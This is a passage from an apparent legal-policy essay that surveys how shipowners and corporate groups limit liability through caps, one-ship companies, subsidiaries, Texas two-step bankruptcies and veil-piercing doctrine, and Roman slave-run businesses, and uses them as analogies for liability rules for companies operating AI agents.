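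The tanker survived, so the fund could be substantial, and a federal judge has refused to let it leave. But the U.S. Code's *General limit of liability* excludes tank vessels from the $420-per-ton top-up for deaths and injuries. If the owners win their cap and the exclusion applies, the injured passengers would share the ordinary fund with the port and the cruise company.

### One company for each ship

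An owner who never gets a cap can still arrange to have little to lose. The usual method takes four steps.

1. The investor forms a holding company, often in a country that asks few questions about who owns it.
2. The holding company forms a new subsidiary for each ship, and the subsidiary buys that ship and nothing else.
3. Each subsidiary borrows against its own ship and hires a management company, usually the same one for the whole fleet, to find a crew and maintain her.
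4. The subsidiary pays its bills and its loan, and passes the rest of the ship's earnings up as dividends.

If each ship is owned by a separate company, a fleet of twenty ships has twenty owners. If one ship sinks after causing $200 million of harm, the other nineteen keep trading. The sunken ship's company may hold nothing but an insurance claim, and the bank is commonly paid first from the hull insurance.

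Liability insurance does not always cover what claimants cannot recover from a shipowner. Shipowners buy it from mutual associations called P&I clubs, whose rules traditionally promise only to reimburse what the owner has already paid. In *The Fanti* and *The Padre Island* (1990), the House of Lords held that cargo owners with claims against insolvent shipowners could not collect from the clubs, because the shipowners had never paid those claims. Some rules, such as those for oil pollution, require shipowners to carry insurance and let victims claim directly from the insurer.

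One-ship companies also defeat sister-ship arrest, a remedy that many countries adopted under a 1952 convention. It lets a claimant arrest another ship with the same owner if the ship that did the harm has sunk or stays out of reach. In *The Evpo Agnic* (1988), claimants arrested a ship over the loss of cargo on another ship in the same group. The English Court of Appeal released the arrested ship because a different company owned each ship, and the judges would not treat the shareholders as the real owners.

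Courts in most countries take the same view unless the company is a sham. Since 1983, however, South African legislation has let a claimant arrest an "associated ship", meaning one whose owner is controlled by the same person who controlled the offending ship's owner. A fleet owner therefore cannot escape liability by splitting the fleet among separate companies, at least when one of the ships calls at a South African port. The drawback is that a supplier who trusted the company that owns ship B may have to share the ship's value with people injured by ship A, although the supplier could at least have checked who controlled the fleet.

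Like the firm that separated its hotels from its oil fields, an owner may split a fleet just to get cheaper loans. The amount of insurance the owner buys is a better clue to the motive than the fleet's structure. An owner who buys full liability cover for each ship has much less to gain from using the split to avoid liability.

### Choosing a flag

A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it. That country sets the ship's safety standards and its crew's working conditions, and is supposed to enforce them. International law requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag, but there is no agreed definition of that phrase, and many countries register foreigners' ships for a fee, under what critics call flags of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, and most of the owners live elsewhere.

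The choice of flag does less to help shipowners escape accident victims' claims than one might expect. A ship that hits a bridge in Baltimore faces an American court whatever flag it flies. Ports can also inspect foreign ships and detain defective ones. Such inspections put some of the *Atlantic Asphalt*'s earlier defects into public records.

The flag matters more to crews, because courts often apply the flag country's law to a sailor's injury. The US Supreme Court did not apply the flag country's law in *Hellenic Lines v. Rhoditis* (1970). A Greek sailor was hurt in New Orleans on a Greek ship belonging to a Greek company, and his contract called for Greek law. But the man who held more than 95% of the company's shares lived in the United States and ran the business from there. The Court let the sailor sue under the more generous American statute.

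### Abandoned crews and false flags

The one-ship company and the distant flag do the most damage when a ship stops being worth keeping. Suppose an old ship would fetch $3 million and her company owes $5 million to its bank, suppliers and crew. If the shareholders paid another month's wages, they would not get the money back, because the creditors take whatever the ship fetches. So the shareholders stop paying and stop answering messages. The crew have a maritime lien for their wages, but they may wait on board for months, short of food and fuel, until a court sells the ship. If they leave, they may lose their best chance of getting paid.

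The International Transport Workers' Federation, a worldwide federation of unions, counted 312 abandoned ships in 2024 and 410 in 2025. The ships counted in 2025 had more than 6,200 seafarers aboard. Some of the rise may come from better reporting, but the true number is probably higher because the count leaves out ships whose crews never contact a union or an authority.

Owners who carry sanctioned oil use the same tools for a different purpose. They hold old tankers through companies with no visible owner, rename them, change their flags, and sometimes fly the flag of a country that never registered the ship. Such a ship's insurance may be worthless, so after a spill, people on the coast might find neither an owner nor an insurer to claim against. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a Finnish research group, found that more than 100 tankers in the Russian trade flew a false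 flag during the first nine months of 2025 and carried about €4.7 billion worth of oil while doing so.

Governments have seized some of these ships, with mixed results. The tanker *Bella 1*, also known as *Marinera* and later as *Era*, reportedly reached Bangladesh for scrapping in November 2026 while her Russian owner was fighting the American government's sale of her (The Maritime Executive, *Russian Owner of Notorious Tanker Challenge US Sale as It Reaches Scrappers*, 2026). German authorities have detained the tanker *Eventin* but were still in court over her oil in August 2026 (The Maritime Executive, *Legal Battle for Germany to Sell Oil from Detained Shadow Tanker*). An American judge has dismissed the government's forfeiture claim to a tanker that it seized off Venezuela a year ago (The Maritime Executive, *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela*,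 2026).

Ports and insurers can still recognise a large merchant ship after she is renamed, because every such ship has a number from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency. The number, 9697428 for the *Dali*, stays with the hull until the ship is scrapped, but it doesn't show who profits from her.

### What shipowners say for the cap

The shipping industry's main defence of liability caps is that they make ships easier to insure. An insurer can price a known maximum more easily than an open-ended risk, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs argues that the American cap gives marine insurers a baseline for their rates and affects the cost of shipping goods. On this view, without any cap, one disaster could exceed the cover an owner can buy, and smaller owners would leave the trade or go uninsured.

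The *Dali* case weakens this as an argument for the American figure. The ship's owner and manager agreed to pay more than fifty times the proposed cap, and Maryland treated their insurance as part of what was available. Insurers were evidently willing to cover ships for far more than a damaged hull is worth. They might fairly reply that they could offer so much because most claims never get near it, but that supports a cap close to what owners can insure, not one that falls when the ship sinks.

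Owners also argue that a cap brings quick payment, because they can put up a fixed sum and let the claimants divide it without suing in several courts. The convention comes closer to this, since claimants rarely have much chance of breaking its cap. In the American system, disputes over who knew what can last for years. The families of the six men in Baltimore waited more than two years for a settlement.

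Congress has tended to change the Act in response to individual disasters. After 34 people died in a fire on the dive boat *Conception* in 2019, Congress exempted certain small passenger vessels from the cap in 2022. A bill introduced after the *Dali* accident would have raised the limit for foreign ships to as much as ten times the value of ship and cargo but kept the old limit for American ones, so an owner could have lowered the cap by switching to the American flag. Congress has not passed the bill.

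### Choices for the drafter

Anyone drafting a new legal status has to decide first whether to cap liability at all, because the entity's limited liability already protects its owners. If insurers will take part only with a cap, its size should not depend on what is left after the accident. Tonnage works for ships because it is easy to measure and roughly tracks the harm a ship can do. AI agents have no obvious equivalent. The number of copies running or the value of the transactions they handle might serve, but an operator could understate either more easily than a shipowner could understate a ship's size.

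Anyone drafting a liability cap must also decide what conduct forfeits it. A test based on what managers knew gives victims leverage but leads to years of litigation, and it may tempt managers to avoid learning about problems. Counting what they should have found out reduces that temptation. Whichever test the drafter chooses, a separate fund for deaths and injuries is worth having, with no exemption for the most dangerous kinds of business.

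Capping liability separately for each entity gives owners a reason to form more of them. One answer is South Africa's rule, which lets victims claim against other entities under the same control. The case for such a rule is stronger for AI agents than for ships, because a new ship costs millions, while setting up another company with another copy of an agent costs very little.

Finally, the drafter must choose whose law applies. The state that registers an entity can reasonably govern its internal affairs, such as who may vote and how managers are appointed. For injuries, a good starting point is Hansmann and Kraakman's rule that the law of the place of the accident sets the limit on liability. But owners will also shop among courts, as the *Titanic*'s owner did, so the statute should also forbid its own courts to substitute a lower cap.

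## When one business becomes many companies: subsidiaries and the courts' response

Owners who put each ship in a separate company rely on limited liability, which protects even a shareholder who owns nearly all of a company and formed it to avoid being personally responsible for its debts. The House of Lords settled this in Salomon v Salomon (1897), a case about a boot maker.

### From Salomon to the parent company

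In 1892 Aron Salomon sold his east London boot-making business to a new limited company. The law required seven shareholders, so his wife and five of his children took one share each and he held the other 20,001. He left £10,000 of the price as a loan to the company, secured on its property. The company soon failed, and the secured debt left almost nothing for its suppliers.

The liquidator, who was winding the company up, argued that Salomon should pay. According to The Heritage Portal, the Court of Appeal agreed because it considered the company to be Salomon in another form, acting as his agent. The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Salomon v A. Salomon and Company, Limited*, decided in November 1896 and reported in 1897. Lord Halsbury reasoned that a properly formed company was "like any other independent person" and that its founders' motives did not matter. Salomon had gained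 little from the arrangement, and by then he was so poor that the case report lists him as a pauper.

The suppliers had given credit to a firm with "Limited" in its name, and the judges did not have to consider claims by strangers the company had injured. But the rule covered every kind of claim and every kind of shareholder, including another company. American states generally barred companies from owning shares in other companies until New Jersey allowed it at the end of the 1880s. Phillip Blumberg argued in *Limited Liability and Corporate Groups* (1986) that courts then gave parent companies a protection designed for individual investors, without asking whether the reasons for it still applied.

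Most of the usual justifications for limited liability do not apply to a parent that owns all of a subsidiary. Nobody trades the subsidiary's shares, and the parent has no fellow shareholders whose wealth it needs to check. The parent's own limited liability already protects its investors. Keeping the two companies' assets separate still helps lenders, but it would do so even if accident victims could claim against the parent.

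### Two taxis to a company

In 1962 a New York taxi ran down John Walkovszky. The cab belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, one of ten companies that William Carlton controlled. Each company owned two cabs and nothing else, and each cab carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the minimum the state allowed (Caddell, in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*). Walkovszky sued Carlton and all ten companies.

Other taxi owners had used this arrangement before Carlton. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), a trial judge of the New York Supreme Court described 300 cabs divided among 150 companies with identical officers. One office handled the injury claims, and the judge inferred that the same mechanics, dispatchers and bookkeepers served every cab. The claims staff told him they could offer no more than $3,500, because the company had only a $5,000 bond and two cabs worth $2,300 each. In *Johnson v. Rawn Taxi,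 Inc* (1958), decided by the same court, the owner controlled 15 other companies with 40 or 50 more cabs.

Those figures allow a rough comparison between what an injured person could reach and what a single company would have held. The Carlton rows use the 1958 value of a cab.

| Fleet | One two-cab company | One company owning the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cabs in 150 companies (1958) | $9,600 | $695,000 |
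| Carlton's 20 cabs, without mortgages | $14,600 | $56,000 |
| Carlton's 20 cabs, mortgaged to full value | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Each figure adds the cabs' value to the insurance or bond for a single accident. Splitting the large fleet removed nearly 99% of what a victim could claim. For Carlton's smaller fleet, the split mattered less than the low insurance and the mortgages. Keating's dissent in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* noted that the cabs were apparently mortgaged and that creditors could not reach the valuable taxi licences. Even so, a single company would have had the earnings of twenty cabs to protect, and so more reason to buy better insurance.

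New York's highest court rejected the claim against Carlton in 1966. Judge Stanley Fuld separated two arguments that Walkovszky had combined. If the ten companies were really fragments of one business, Walkovszky could reach the assets of all ten, but Carlton himself would owe nothing. To reach Carlton's own property, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton was running the business as an individual and ignoring the companies. Carrying only the legal minimum of insurance did not show that, and Fuld thought that if the minimum was too low, raising it was the legislature's job.

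Judge Keating replied that Carlton had "intentionally undercapitalized" the companies to avoid paying for accidents that a large taxi fleet was bound to cause. He thought legislators had set the insurance minimum for owners who could afford no more, and had not meant to protect those who deliberately kept their companies short of money. Walkovszky then rewrote his complaint to allege that Carlton had run the business personally, and the courts let the case proceed.

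### Bhopal and the choice of court

On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Indian officials have put the deaths at more than 5,000, and campaigners' estimates are much higher. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, which was 50.9% owned by an American company, Union Carbide Corporation.

Victims sued the parent, Union Carbide, in the United States, where damages were larger and the company had its assets. India's government, which had taken over the victims' claims by statute, told the American court that Indian courts could not handle a case of this size. Union Carbide defended the quality of India's courts. In 1986 Judge John Keenan sent the case to India on condition that Union Carbide accept the Indian courts' authority, and an appeals court largely upheld his decision.

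The Indian government then claimed more than $3 billion, arguing that a multinational group is one enterprise and is responsible for a dangerous plant. Union Carbide said that the Indian company had run the plant itself and that a worker had sabotaged it. In 1988 a state high court disregarded the corporate structure and ordered the parent to make an interim payment of about $190 million. Union Carbide appealed, and in February 1989 India's Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million for all the civil claims. More than half a million people eventually received a share, which averaged under $1,000 before interest. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to reopen the settlement.

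The parent paid most of the $470 million, so the subsidiary did not shield it completely. But the subsidiary's minority partners and separate management gave the parent a serious defence, and moving the case to India removed the threat of an American jury. Nobody can say how much each factor reduced the amount, because the parties settled before any court finally decided whether the parent was liable.

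### Cape closes its American company

Cape Industries, an English company, mined asbestos in South Africa through subsidiaries and sold some of it to a factory in Tyler, Texas. When workers there fell ill, the first group to sue settled with Cape and other defendants for $20 million. Cape then closed its American marketing subsidiary, and a Liechtenstein entity and a new Illinois company took over the selling. When a second group of about 200 people sued, Cape did not appear, and the Texas court awarded them about $15.7 million.

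Cape had no American assets worth seizing, so the claimants had to enforce the judgment in England. English courts would enforce it only if Cape had been present in the United States or had accepted the Texas court's authority. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990) the Court of Appeal held that Cape had done neither, because the American companies' business was their own. The judges also objected that the Texas court had set damages without assessing individual injuries. They accepted that Cape had arranged its group so that any future liability would fall on another company, and held that the right to do this was "inherent in our corporate law".

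Cape could ignore the American court because its property was in England. Union Carbide could not have ignored a New York court in the same way. A corporate group can therefore gain more from splitting into separate companies when the one that holds the assets is in another country. English courts later became more useful to people injured abroad. In *Lubbe v Cape* (2000), the House of Lords let thousands of South African claimants sue Cape in England, partly because they had no realistic way to pay for the case in South Africa.

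### The Texas two-step

Carlton divided his business before his cab hit anyone, but the Texas two-step lets a company divide itself after people have been injured and claims have begun to arrive. A Texas statute allows a company to split into two new ones, divide its assets and debts between them as it likes, and cease to exist. One new company takes the business. The other takes the injury claims and files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised reorganisation that automatically freezes lawsuits against it. Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building-products company, was the first to try this, in 2017 (Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026)).

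The building-materials maker CertainTeed paid $1.5 billion on asbestos claims between 2002 and 2019, and was spending over $100 million a year on claims and lawyers. In 2019 it transferred all these liabilities to a new company, DBMP, along with $25 million in cash and a smaller business valued at $150 million (American Bankruptcy Institute's *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC*). Those assets alone would have covered less than two years of spending at that rate. But the new CertainTeed signed a funding agreement with no limit, promising to cover DBMP's asbestos liabilities and bankruptcy costs. After DBMP filed for bankruptcy, the court also froze claims against the new CertainTeed, its affiliates and its distributors, although none of them was bankrupt.

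Companies defend the device as a fairer way to pay victims. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and bankruptcy law allows a company to set up a trust for present and future victims, so that early claimants do not take all the money. Jury verdicts also vary widely. Johnson & Johnson won many trials over claims that its baby powder caused cancer, but one jury awarded 22 women billions of dollars. Singapore Management University's *The Third Circuit's New One-Step* recounts the company's argument that claimants would collect more through a bankruptcy plan than through the ordinary courts.

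### Three failures for Johnson & Johnson

Johnson & Johnson placed its talc liabilities in a company called LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy in 2021. More than 40,000 lawsuits were pending when the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled in January 2023 (Bloomberg Law's *J&J Bankruptcy Ruling Knocks Money Deal in ‘Texas Two-Step’* (2023)). The court ended the bankruptcy because LTL was not in financial distress. LTL could call on Johnson & Johnson for up to $61.5 billion under a contract the judges compared to a disguised cash machine (Reorg (2023)).

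LTL's first case was dismissed because it had too much financial backing to qualify for bankruptcy, so within hours it cut its parent's funding promise to $30 billion and filed again. The bankruptcy court dismissed the second case after a four-day trial (American Bankruptcy Institute's *LTL Management LLC*).

The third attempt used another new company, Red River Talc, and a court in Houston. The plan offered about $9 billion to settle some 90,000 cases, according to The Texas Lawbook. Judge Christopher Lopez dismissed the case on 31 March 2025, citing irregularities in the claimants' vote and the unreasonably short time that thousands of them had to vote, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. He also thought the plan needed rethinking after the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision on Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. That decision generally bars bankruptcy judges from ending claims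 against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent.

The company went back to defending lawsuits, and in July 2026 it offered $5.5 billion to settle about 76,000 remaining ovarian cancer claims, or roughly $72,000 each. The deal depends on at least 95% of the claims joining, and the company would pay no more than $3 billion of it in 2027 (Johnson & Johnson (2026)).

The smaller sum is weak support for the company's argument that bankruptcy would have paid more, because the rejected plan would also have covered future claims, while the new offer covers only existing ones. The claimants' position had also weakened. Days before the deal, a federal judge had ordered them to show why the remaining claims should survive, because their experts could not link the company's powder to particular cancers (Chapman (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement*). Johnson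 & Johnson maintains that its talc is safe. The case is therefore better evidence of delay than of unpaid damages, since the three bankruptcies kept the lawsuits on hold for more than three years, whether the claims were strong or weak (Consumers Association of Penang's *Johnson & Johnson to Pay $5.5 Billion Settlement in Talc Cancer Lawsuit* (2026)).

### Where the device stands in 2026

The two-step still works in the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes North Carolina, at least in that the bankruptcy cases continue and the lawsuits stay frozen. On 11 February 2026 the court refused, by two to one, to let three asbestos claimants sue DBMP outside the bankruptcy. To show bad faith there, claimants must prove both that the company had an improper purpose and that the reorganisation is objectively hopeless. Hopelessness is hard to prove when the company has a rich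 backer. Thompson Coburn's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Denial of Stay Relief in Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026) quotes Judge King, who wrote in dissent that the circuit had become a "safe haven" for very wealthy companies.

The same funding agreement therefore defeats a bankruptcy case in New Jersey and helps one in North Carolina. On 1 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the bankruptcy of Bestwall, which Georgia-Pacific created. By then Bestwall had been bankrupt for more than eight years, and Law360's *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11* reports that Bestwall's chief legal officer admitted the company was exploring further bankruptcy filings. The DBMP claimants have since asked the Court to decide whether a two-step filing lacks good faith, and by November critics were again urging it to resolve the circuit split (Law360's *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets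 Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step*).

Asbestos victims may live only a year or two after diagnosis, so a fair trust that opens after nine years is of little use to them, even if the promise to pay is uncapped.

### Asking a court to pierce the veil

Claimants' best-known remedy is to ask a judge to pierce the veil and make the owners pay. American judges usually ask whether the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and whether the owner used it to commit a fraud or an injustice that caused the loss. They look for mixed bank accounts, missing records, owners who treat the company's money as their own, and too little capital. A careful owner can avoid most of these problems with some paperwork.

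Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) counted about 1,600 reported American cases and found that judges pierced the veil in 40% of them. The rate was 42% in contract cases and 31% in tort cases, which involve injuries and other wrongs. If accident victims deserve more protection than lenders, the tort rate should be the higher of the two. Thompson found no case in which a court had made the shareholders of a publicly traded company pay.

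Later studies found different rates. Peter Oh (2010) examined nearly 3,000 cases and found that judges pierced the veil in almost half, slightly more often for tort claimants than for contract claimants. John Matheson (2009) looked only at parents and subsidiaries and found a rate of about a fifth. All these rates come from disputes that ended in a written opinion. People with hopeless claims rarely sue, and owners with hopeless defences settle, so none of the rates measures an ordinary victim's chance of success.

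English judges pierce the veil much less often. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), a divorce case, Lord Sumption limited the power to cases where someone uses a company to evade a legal duty they already have. An owner who forms a company to protect his money from future accident victims has no such duty yet, so the doctrine does not apply to him. Another judge in the case wrote that piercing the veil is "not a doctrine at all", only a label for various exceptions, and he repeated the remark in a lecture (Lincoln's Inn, 2018).

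### Suing the parent for its own conduct

A claimant can also argue that the parent itself did something wrong, without asking the court to pierce the veil. The Supreme Court set out the US rule for pollution in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A Michigan chemical plant had contaminated its site, and the government wanted the owner's former parent to pay for the cleanup. The Court held unanimously that controlling a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent liable. The parent must have run the plant itself, managing operations related to pollution. When someone is an officer of both companies, courts presume that they make decisions about the plant on the subsidiary's behalf, unless the claimant shows otherwise. Economists later found that subsidiaries polluted more once parents had this protection.

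English courts have opened a wider route to parent companies through ordinary negligence law. David Chandler developed asbestosis after working for a Cape subsidiary that no longer existed and had no insurance for the disease. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal made the parent pay because it knew more than the subsidiary about asbestos, knew that the workplace was unsafe, and had intervened in the subsidiary's affairs. Chandler won 22 years after the Texas claimants lost, and the court did not pierce the corporate veil.

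In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court allowed about 1,800 Zambian villagers to sue a mining company and its English parent in London over polluted water. The court held that a parent's duty depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the relevant activity. A parent may also owe a duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries, even when it does not. In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the court applied the same approach to oil spills in Nigeria and warned judges against deciding such cases before seeing the parent's internal documents. Both rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead, not that a parent was liable. That permission still matters a good deal, since *Vedanta* ended in a settlement.

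This approach rewards parent companies for not supervising their subsidiaries. A parent that sends safety inspectors to its subsidiary creates evidence against itself, so it is safer asking no questions. The operator of an AI agent would have the same incentive if the law made it liable only when it monitored the agent closely. Drafters can avoid this by basing liability on the power to control, whether or not the owner uses it.

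### Undoing the transfer

Fraudulent-transfer law lets creditors recover property that a debtor transferred at their expense, without having to prove that the company was a sham. Under Texas law, for example, creditors can challenge a transfer that the debtor made with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud them. They can also challenge one for which the debtor did not receive reasonably equivalent value, if the debtor was in a weak enough financial position (Freeman Law's *Fraudulent Transfers Under Texas Law*).

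This remedy has produced large recoveries. By 2006 the oil company Kerr-McGee had moved its valuable oil and gas business into a new company and left decades of pollution claims with its old chemical business, renamed Tronox. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. A judge ruled in 2013 that the transfer was fraudulent, and Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, settled for $5.15 billion.

The funding agreement in a two-step exists largely to defeat this claim. In August 2026 DBMP's asbestos claimants argued that the agreement was only an IOU. The statutes do not count an "unperformed promise" to furnish support as value. The companies' lawyer replied that this exclusion was meant for family care, such as looking after a sick grandmother, and that otherwise almost any commercial funding contract would be open to attack. No court had decided the question before (Neifeld, in *Critical Texas Two-Step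 Valuation Question in DBMP Fraudulent Transfer Suit Under Advisement*). Judge Ashley Austin Edwards has since ordered a trial on whether the split was a fraudulent transfer. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value* indicates that she did not accept that the promise was worthless as a matter of law.

A stronger promise from the parent makes it harder to explain why the subsidiary needs bankruptcy, but a weaker one makes the split look more like a fraudulent transfer. The Fourth Circuit has so far let companies avoid this tradeoff.

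Fraudulent-transfer law would have done little for Walkovszky, because Carlton's companies never had much money to give away. If a company starts with almost nothing and stays that way, creditors have no transfer to undo unless its owner has been taking out money it needed.

### Treating the group as one business

Adolf Berle proposed in 1947 that courts should look at the actual business rather than the separate companies its owners had divided it into. This approach, called enterprise liability, would have let the victim in the 1958 taxi case claim against every company in the fleet. Judge Fuld was willing to consider it for Carlton's companies, but most courts have been less receptive. The judges in *Adams* rejected it, and in 2008 the Texas Supreme Court refused to make affiliated companies liable for each other merely because they operated as a single business.

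Holding one company in a group liable for another has worked better where lawmakers or regulators wanted it. The European Commission fines parent companies for price-fixing by their subsidiaries, and in *Akzo Nobel* (2009) the EU's highest court confirmed a presumption that a parent exercises decisive influence over a subsidiary if it owns all the shares. The parent must prove otherwise and rarely can. South Africa's associated-ship rule applies the same idea to fleets. In both systems the test is control, which claimants can usually establish from share registers.

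Fuld pointed out that enterprise liability combines the companies' assets but does not make the individual who owns them liable. An owner who pays out each company's profits every month would leave the combined business nearly as poor as the separate companies.

### Should the shield bind accident victims at all?

The remedies above all keep limited liability but make exceptions to it. Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 article proposes removing it altogether for injury claims and making shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings, as California once did. To stop shareholders from selling their shares to avoid liability, the proposal would hold liable those who owned shares when the managers first learned that large claims were likely or when the claims were filed, whichever came first.

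Defenders of the present rule have several answers. Stephen Bainbridge argued in *Abolishing Veil Piercing* (2001) that judges apply the existing exceptions so unpredictably that the law would be better without them. A firm promise of limited liability at least lets people plan. Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that financial markets would defeat unlimited liability, because shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom American courts cannot reach. Collecting small sums from thousands of shareholders would also be expensive. Others expect parent companies to sell their riskiest work to small independent firms, which might be less careful than a subsidiary.

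Grundfest's objection is serious for large public companies. But injury claims seldom bankrupt those companies, so the rule would seldom be needed, and California's experience suggests that investors will tolerate it. Mark Weinstein (2003) found no clear effect on share prices when the state ended proportional liability in 1931, although shareholders there had rarely had to pay under it. Neither objection is strong for a wholly owned subsidiary, because its only shareholder is the parent company, which is often named in public records and can be made to pay with a single judgment.

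The fear about independent firms is better founded. Many of their owners have little personal wealth, so unlimited liability would add little to what victims could collect, and only insurance or a deposit would help. Removing protection from parent companies that keep dangerous work in the group would therefore push some of that work outside it, but this does not justify protecting those parents.

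A company formed to operate an AI agent will probably be closer to one of Carlton's taxi companies than to a public corporation, with one owner or a few who choose how much money to put in. The benefits of limited liability for people with scattered investments hardly apply to such a company. Its owners can still argue that a new technology carries risks nobody can price, and that they would not build it if one accident could cost them everything. A legislature might accept that argument and cap what they owe, but it would be choosing to leave the rest of the loss with the people the agent injures, who can price the risk no better and earn nothing from taking it.

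## What the entity must hold: the slave's fund, bonds and compulsory insurance

William Carlton's taxi companies each carried the minimum insurance allowed in New York, and the court left it to the legislature to require more. A legislature that does so must decide how much an entity must hold, who checks that it does, and whose claims are paid first. Roman lawyers worked on the same problems for businesses run by slaves.

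### The slave's fund

Roman law treated slaves as property. A slave owned nothing and could not be sued, so under the old civil law a supplier who gave him credit could not enforce the debt against him or his master. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, describe how this became a problem once Rome's conquests had filled large households with slaves who managed shops and ships, because suppliers were reluctant to deal with them. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of lawsuits, gradually created six kinds of action against the master.

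In three of the six, the master owed the whole debt. These applied when he had ordered the particular deal or put the slave in charge of a ship or other business. The second-century jurist Gaius explained, in a textbook that the Ames Foundation reprints in part, that people who deal with a slave on his master's authority are really giving credit to the master.

The other actions limited the master's liability. Under the actio de peculio, he owed no more than the value of the slave's peculium, a fund he had set aside for the slave to manage. A peculium could include money, land, debts that customers owed, and even other slaves. It all remained the master's property, and he could enlarge it, shrink it or take it back. But he was liable up to its value even if he had forbidden people to deal with the slave. These rules survive mainly in the Digest, a sixth-century compilation of jurists' writings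 that Scott (1932) translated in *The Digest or Pandects*.

*Early elements of the corporate form* points out that Roman masters and modern shareholders acquired limited liability in opposite ways. The praetors raised masters' liability from nothing to the value of the fund, while legislatures reduced shareholders' liability, which had covered the whole debt. A fund of the same size can therefore help or hurt creditors, depending on what the owner would owe without it. If ordinary law already makes the operator of an AI agent pay for the harm the agent does, replacing that duty with a fund makes victims worse off.

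### Dividing a fund of 100

If a peculium was worth 100, the slave might owe 150 to suppliers and 50 to his master for a loan to the business. Under the actio de peculio, the master deducted his own claim before anyone else collected, so he recovered his loan in full and left 50 for the suppliers, a third of what they were owed. The jurist Ulpian justified this by presuming that the master had been quicker than other creditors to pursue his own slave. Among the suppliers, whoever won judgment first collected first.

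The actio tributoria took this priority away from a master who knew that the slave was trading with the peculium and did not object. He then had to share with the other creditors in proportion to their claims. The slave's debts come to 200 and the fund to 100, so every creditor gets half of what he is owed, which is 75 for the suppliers and 25 for the master. In an example by the jurist Julian, in Scott's translation, outsiders had lent 30 to a business with stock worth 30, and the master had lent 15. The master took back all 15, but his share was only 10, so he had to pay the extra 5.

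This action reached only the trading stock and what came from it, such as the shop's equipment and money from sales. The table shows why this limit mattered.

| Peculium of 100 | Suppliers (owed 150) | Master (owed 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Actio de peculio | 50 | 50 |
| Actio tributoria, everything in trading stock | 75 | 25 |
| Actio tributoria, trading stock of 60 | 45 | 15, plus the 40 outside the business |

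If the stock was worth less than about 67, the suppliers recovered more by claiming on the whole peculium and accepting the master's deduction. A supplier had to choose one action for each debt, and he needed to know what the slave owed his master to choose well.

A master who expected a lawsuit might empty the fund. If he took 40 from the fund of 100, the suppliers would get only 10 after his deduction. The praetor therefore added back whatever the master had removed in bad faith, which restored the suppliers' 50. The rule also covered a master who let the slave get his affairs into trouble at the creditors' expense, but not one who used the money to pay a genuine outside creditor. Once the master had paid the missing amount to one claimant, he owed the others nothing on that ground.

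Modern company law is more favourable to owners than Roman law was in one respect. Aron Salomon knew everything about his company's business, and his secured loan still ranked ahead of its suppliers' claims. American bankruptcy courts can rank an owner's loan below other debts, but usually only if the owner has behaved unfairly. The Roman test also had a weakness, because a master who knew nothing of the slave's trade kept his priority. Parent companies that avoid supervising their subsidiaries benefit from ignorance in a similar way.

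### Injuries and the limits of the Roman evidence

The actio de peculio mainly concerned contracts. If a slave stole from someone or injured them, the master had to pay the damages or hand over the slave. That is closer to a shipowner giving up the ship than to a company's limited liability. A master who paid could deduct the damages from the peculium, so part of the loss could fall on the slave's suppliers. Writers who cite the peculium as a model for machines that cause accidents are borrowing a device the Romans used mostly for claims by people who had chosen to deal with the slave.

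Ulpian also considered a slave with two shops, one in a district called the Bucinum and the other across the Tiber. He would have each shop's creditors share only that shop's stock, so that neither group made up its losses at the other's expense. For a slave who made cloaks and also wove linen, he reasoned that each creditor "gave credit rather to the business than to the party himself". That makes sense for suppliers, who can choose a shop, but not for a pedestrian hit by one of Carlton's cabs, who had no choice about which cab hit him.

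Lenders had reason to be wary of this arrangement. In AD 222 a man named Callistus, who had contracted with a slave, asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue the owner for more than the slave's fund (peculium) held. According to Zwalve's *Callistus's Case*, the owner had insisted that he was liable only up to that amount. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020) argue in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* that such worries helped keep these businesses small. Roman accounts listed debts and credits by date, without double entry or outside audit, and no single lender could limit how much the slave borrowed from others.

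Several historians whom Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci cite doubt that a slave with a peculium resembled a company at all. Most of the evidence is jurists' discussions of difficult cases, so it shows what masters could do to creditors but not how often they did it. Modern researchers can use firm-level records to compare how businesses behave before and after a rule change.

### Do owners move danger into small firms?

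Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied harms such as cancers that appear decades after exposure. They reasoned that large companies have a strong motive to avoid claims for such harms and plenty of time to do it, for example by handing the dangerous stage of production to a small firm. Hansmann and Kraakman cite the fast entry of small firms into hazardous industries, which Ringleb and Wiggins's regressions linked to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

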